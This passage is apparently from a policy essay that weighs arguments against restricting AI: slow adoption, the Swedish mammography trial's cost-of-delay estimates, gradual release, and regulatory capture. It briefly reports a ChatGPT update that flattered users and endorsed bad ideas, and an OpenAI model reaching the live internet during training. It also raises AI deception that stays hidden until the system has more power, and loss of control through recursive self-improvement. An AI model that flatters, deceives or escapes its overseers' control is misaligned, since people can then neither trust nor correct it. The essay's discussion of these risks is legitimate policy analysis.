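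Supporters of continued deployment would rather build resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it, than limit who may build or obtain powerful AI. They argue that when a fraudster asks a model for a persuasive email, the model cannot distinguish fraud from marketing, so email filters and secure browsers protect people better than training the model to refuse. They make a similar case for screening purchases of dangerous biological materials. They also argue that licences for building models would leave everyone dependent on a few companies, and a flaw in one company's model could then affect thousands of products.

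These replies are compatible with rules on use. Narayanan and Kapoor write that governments "can and must regulate" new uses with serious consequences, and they think regulators are right to focus more on use than on development. They exclude military AI from their analysis.

Narayanan and Kapoor's best-known critics belong to the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon far exceeds human abilities. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the project objects that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users, when the most aggressive ones set the pace. A hospital may take years to buy a system that predicts sepsis, but its doctors can open a chatbot today. The project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

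Narayanan and Kapoor interpret such figures differently. In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they cited an American Medical Association survey in which only about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024. Many of the others who used AI used it for tasks such as transcribing notes. The two surveys evidently measured different things, and neither shows how often a chatbot changed a patient's treatment.

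The critics are right that averages can hide the danger. One tax office harmed tens of thousands of Dutch families, even though most public bodies were slower to adopt such models. The AI Futures Project worries most about adoption by governments, armies and AI laboratories, which can adopt AI before the rest of the economy does.

### Slow adoption and fast progress

The figures for 2026 support the claim that adoption is slow. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau data that Fortune reported in December in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, although more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do. Gallup found in the third quarter that 16% of US employees used AI at work every day. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, the same share as before.

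In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon do better. The Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, but employs 55% more radiologists than it did in 2016, according to Prospect.

Capability has risen much faster. In November 2025 Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement in which Narayanan, Kapoor and three *AI 2027* authors forecast that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof (described in Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse*) of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem in theoretical computer science. If mathematics counts as science, that forecast was off by more than two years.

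This does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor's main claim that the effects of AI would be gradual even if capabilities advanced rapidly. They have so far been right about the economy. Their argument about safety is weaker, because someone can use AI to attack a hospital's computers before the hospital adopts AI itself.

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson asked whether AI is a normal technology. He thought its dangers justified extraordinary government action, such as stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan then conceded, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* in May 2026, that attackers can skip the slow process of adoption. Their case for resilience therefore depends on whether a new capability helps defenders more than attackers, and they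 argue that it often has. Programs that find software flaws faster than any person have been freely available for years, and defenders have made good use of them.

Supporters also doubt that restrictions can achieve much, because models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. However, they accept that limiting access may help in the short run, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended.

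Slow adoption is also a problem for resilience, the remedy Kapoor and Narayanan propose. If a hospital takes years to adopt a useful AI product, it may take just as long to adopt a defence against AI. The backlog of unrepaired software flaws that followed the release of Claude Mythos suggests that this is already happening. Resilience requires many institutions to act, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that "we are not great at normal policymaking" in the United States. A government can reasonably invest in resilience while restricting access to a dangerous capability until the defences are ready.

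Their essay also offers a test of when a restriction needs special justification. A measure is more "extraordinary" if it acts before harm has appeared, burdens people other than those who cause the harm, or bypasses ordinary lawmaking. The EU's ban on nudification apps scores low on all three, because the apps had already hurt people, the ban is aimed mainly at companies that sell or carelessly enable them, and elected legislators passed it. Requiring a licence to train large models would score higher on the first two, even if a parliament enacted the requirement.

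Narayanan allows one large exception to his view. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, presented at a machine-learning conference in Seoul in July 2026, he said the framework holds unless a sharp break occurs, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors. He takes that possibility seriously but says he is not losing sleep over it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that full recursive self-improvement might make people more likely to lose control of AI. The slow adoption of AI by businesses such as bakeries and law firms is poor evidence about that risk, because the laboratories can use each new model as soon as they finish training it.

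### What delay costs

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that slowing AI would lead to preventable deaths, and called allowing them "a form of murder". The accusation is extreme, but he is right that waiting harms some people. Breast cancer screening provides some of the best evidence of what they might lose.

In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the final results of a Swedish trial that enrolled women between April 2021 and December 2022. The researchers randomly assigned 53,043 women to screening with AI and 52,872 to standard screening, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each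 mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. It sent the riskiest mammograms to two radiologists and the rest to one.

| | With AI | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of these cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

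The AI group also needed 44% less reading by radiologists, who are in short supply.

Gommers and colleagues mainly tested whether screening with AI would miss more cancers that then appeared between screenings. There were 82 such cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, a 12% lower rate, but the difference was not statistically significant. The results are compatible with anything from 35% fewer of these cancers to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance that AI would pass if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, so it passed narrowly. They showed that AI was not much worse on this measure, but did not establish that it was better.

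The detection rates imply that screening found about 75 more cancers in the AI group, yet only 11 fewer cancers appeared before the next round. Some of the additional cancers may have been slow-growing ones that the next screening would have caught. Others might never have harmed the women who had them, in which case finding them led to needless treatment. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, points out that the trial measured neither this overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer. The trial therefore did not show that the software saves lives, though that is plausible.

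An estimate of the cost of delay therefore needs an assumption about deaths. Suppose a country screens a million women a year, and AI finds 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, as in Sweden. That makes 1,400 more cancers found. If earlier treatment saves one in 20 of those women, a year's delay costs 70 lives. If it saves one in 100, the delay costs 14, and if all the additional cancers were harmless, it costs none. With the first assumption, different rules have very different effects:

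| Rule | Effect on the screening software | Lives lost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Delay every new use of AI by a year | Blocks it | 70 |
| Ban autonomous weapons | None | 0 |
| Require a hearing before officials stop a benefit | None | 0 |
| Ban nudification apps | None | 0 |
| Require a trial before routine medical use | Blocks it outside the trial until there are results | Up to 70, if it works |

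The harm caused by delay is a serious objection to holding back AI in general. It is no objection to most rules on particular uses, because they would not delay the screening software. A halt on training the largest models probably would not delay it either.

The last rule can delay the use of helpful software. More than four years passed between the first woman joining the Swedish trial and the final results, though hospitals could act sooner on earlier reports about detection and workload. But in 2021 nobody knew whether the software would save lives or lead to more deaths. If those outcomes had seemed equally likely and equally large, adopting it untested would have brought no benefit on average. A trial lets hospitals keep the products that work and reject the others.

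Some products do fail. Epic, which sells medical records software, made a tool to predict sepsis that looked accurate in the company's own tests. In hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases, partly because it relied on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Sánchez also describes a trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnoses, although the model did much better alone. A capable model does not automatically help patients, so anyone who judges the harm of delay by a model's abilities alone will probably exaggerate it.

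Supporters of a general delay can argue that if a year's delay lowered by one in 100,000 the chance of a disaster that would kill 10 million people, it would save 100 lives on average, more than the 70 lost in screening. But a general delay would also hold back many other useful systems, and nobody has a reliable figure for how much it would reduce the risk.

The Swedish trial is an odd example to use against regulation, because demanding evidence first did not stop a useful product from reaching patients. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* notes that the software already had regulatory approval in Europe and the United States. Researchers compared it with ordinary practice, and Swedish regions then began to adopt AI-supported screening more widely. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many have already started.

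### Learning from release

OpenAI has long argued that developers cannot make AI safe entirely in a laboratory. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), it favoured releasing increasingly capable systems gradually, so that society could adapt and the company could learn from each release. On this view, holding back models until they are very powerful would give people less practice with them and make their eventual release more disruptive.

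Developers have discovered problems after release that they had failed to predict. OpenAI expected people to misuse its early language models for political disinformation, but people also used them for spam promoting dubious medical products. In April 2025 it released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse bad ideas. The update had done well in the company's tests, but users noticed the problem and OpenAI withdrew it within days. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, which behaved strangely in long conversations, apparently because its developers had not expected people to talk to it for so long.

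Hospitals can learn in the same way after a product has passed its first tests. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study of more than 460,000 women, found that radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it. The radiologists chose when to use the software, so the comparison is less reliable than one from a randomised trial. But the study showed how AI performed in ordinary clinics, without a trial's careful supervision.

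Learning from deployment works when harm appears quickly, someone records it, and the developer can correct it. A flattering chatbot meets those conditions fairly well. The Dutch tax authority's model did not, because families could not see why officials had chosen them, and it stayed in use for seven years. Developers also learn little from having many users if nobody collects the right evidence. Social media companies have had billions of users for over a decade, yet researchers still disagree about how much harm their algorithms cause.

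The lesson can also come too late to act on. *Can we disarm AI?*, a newspaper-style column by Sunwords, warns that by the time AI settles down, "habits will have hardened" and companies will have invested heavily in particular uses. This is Collingridge's dilemma again. Gradual release helps only if the people in charge have time to notice problems and are willing to reverse the release. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that people came to the internet over years, as computers became cheaper, whereas companies now deliver new AI capabilities to everyone at once. A release that reaches hundreds of millions of people in one day is not really gradual.

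Even a careful release provides little reassurance about rare disasters. Suppose a company gives a model to a small group, who use it 10 million times without a disaster. By a standard statistical rule, the company can be 95% confident only that the risk is below about 3 in 10 million per use. If a full release leads to a billion uses a year, that could still mean up to about 300 disasters a year. The calculation also assumes that later users resemble the first ones, which is false if criminals start looking for weaknesses.

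An excellent record for rude answers would be 300 failures in a billion, but even one failure could be too many if it gave someone instructions that helped them make a pathogen, and the developer could not undo it with an update. Developers would have to test for that danger with supervised experts before release and control who gets access.

Gradual release also does nothing about failures that happen before release. The OpenAI model that reached the live internet in September 2026 was still in training. A system could also behave well on minor tasks but badly once it had more power. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem that developers can detect and correct. But they agreed in the joint statement that evaluations will often miss cases in which AI acts against people's intentions, and that nobody should give AI enough power to cause a catastrophe if it does.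 Anyone who accepts this has a reason to forbid certain uses before the first failure.

### Rules that fail or protect the largest companies

Andreessen's manifesto listed the precautionary principle as an enemy, along with "regulatory capture", in which companies come to control the rules meant to restrain them. A few months earlier, in *Why AI Will Save the World*, he had argued that sincere reformers demand rules to protect the public, and large companies support those rules because they keep out new competitors. He expected leading AI companies to use fear of AI to win such rules against start-ups and freely available models. His firm invests in start-ups, so he had a financial interest in the question.

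Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said on the podcast *No Priors* in January 2026 that respected people had done damage with "doomer" stories, and that executives who ask governments for more regulation have conflicts of interest. He also argued that pessimism discourages the investment that would make AI safer. Huang has a conflict too, since Nvidia sells chips to most of the companies that a slowdown would affect.

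The US government has used both the small-company argument and the rival-state argument. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, partly on the grounds that start-ups would struggle to comply with 50 sets of rules. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, reports that at the United Nations in September 2026 Trump proposed calling the most advanced AI "super intelligence" and repeated that whoever wins it wins. The rival-state argument applies mainly to the most capable systems. RAND, an American research organisation, adds that the value a country gets from AI depends on the benefit left after accidents, misuse and disruption. A country could therefore fall behind by managing the risks badly.

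Officials sometimes extend the argument to rules that would not slow AI development. SpaceWar reports that prominent figures in the White House and Silicon Valley accuse the Future of Life Institute of "doomerism" that would help China. The same article describes a campaign for labels on AI-generated content, a ban on legal personhood for AI systems, and criminal liability for executives whose products cause serious harm. The threat of prison might make companies more cautious about releasing models, but labeling AI-generated content would hardly make the United States lose its lead.

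Evidence supports the worry about large companies. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites when the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018. Within a week, the websites had cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15%, and the supplier market had become 17% more concentrated, partly because Google and Facebook kept more of their business than other suppliers did. Most of the effect had faded by the end of the year, but it lasted in advertising. A large company can spread the cost of lawyers and audits over far more customers than a small one can.

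How much a rule favours large companies depends on its design. California's SB 53 puts its main duties on the largest developers, so it does little to burden start-ups. The ban on nudification apps costs an accounting software company almost nothing. The objection that rules favour large companies is much stronger against a licence to train large models, because a regulator could set conditions that only existing companies can meet. Legislators could reduce the problem by publishing the conditions and letting rejected applicants appeal, but a costly safety requirement would still keep some competitors out.

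Large companies can also benefit when there are no rules, and those with enough influence to shape a regulation may be able to prevent one. In 2023 the US Senate held nine closed "insight forums" on AI, in which technology executives were prominent. Kak and Myers West, who direct the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, called the process a stalling tactic and its proposals "no substitute for enforceable law".

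Historical evidence counts against the claim that regulation usually fails. Narayanan and Kapoor list steamboats, meatpacking, mining and aviation among the industries where companies competed by neglecting safety until regulation made neglect expensive. They also compare Cruise, a self-driving car developer that expanded aggressively and lost its California licence, with Waymo, which moved more cautiously and now leads the market. In their view, losing the licence was a major reason Cruise fell behind. The threat of losing permission for one use of AI gave the safer company an advantage without limiting AI research.

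Martin Wolf of the Financial Times also expects regulation to fail, but for a different reason. In a column reprinted by The Irish Times, he calls AI definitely dangerous and says governments should certainly try to regulate it. Following the historian Niall Ferguson, he sees two linked races, one between companies and one between the United States and China. In his view, the US government will not restrain its companies while it is racing China, and the two governments are not trying to restrain each other.

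Wolf's forecast is about whether governments will act, and it does not imply that their rules would be useless if they did. The forecast is also much more plausible for a treaty on the most advanced AI than for rules on civil uses, which need no agreement with China. Wolf sees some hope in public anxiety about AI, which could make regulation politically easier. He also rejects the idea that only experts should decide, arguing that technology leaders lost any claim to make such decisions for everyone after the damage done by social media.

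### Which replies leave limits on use alone

These positions disagree with one another almost as much as they disagree with supporters of restraint:

| Position | View of the danger | What it opposes | Narrow limits on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Doubt that AI will escape control, but take misuse and inequality seriously | Limits on who may build or obtain AI | Support them where mistakes are serious |
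| Delay costs lives | Need not deny it | General delay | Mostly unaffected |
| Gradual release | Accepts it as a reason to learn early | Keeping models back until they are very powerful | Compatible with them |
| Andreessen in 2023 | Largely denies that AI could destroy humanity | Most new rules made specially for AI | Prefers existing laws against crime |
| Huang | Thinks others exaggerate it | Fear-driven regulation | Depends on the rule |
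| Wolf | Accepts it | Nothing, though he expects regulation to fail | Supports regulation |

Few supporters of continued deployment dismiss the gravest dangers, and even Andreessen accepted that criminals would misuse AI. He answered that fraud and murder are already illegal. That is a fair reply to a proposal that merely repeats the criminal law, but it does not address an officer who takes 20 seconds to approve a target chosen by a machine, or a tax office that ruins a family while following its own rules.

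Others accept the danger and conclude that their own side should move faster. *AI is not normal technology* argues that because AI is so unusual, the West must not slow work on its defences while its adversaries improve their means of attack. This argument supports continued development of air defence and software repair tools, but it does not justify letting companies sell manipulative AI companions to children.

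Narayanan and Kapoor's argument leaves even more room for rules. A review in Jotwell, which covers legal scholarship, notes that it does not extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes and misinformation. In the joint statement with the *AI 2027* team, they went further and agreed that current AI systems should not have autonomous control of nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions. They agreed on this even though the *AI 2027* team expects superintelligence within a decade or so and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the idea makes sense.
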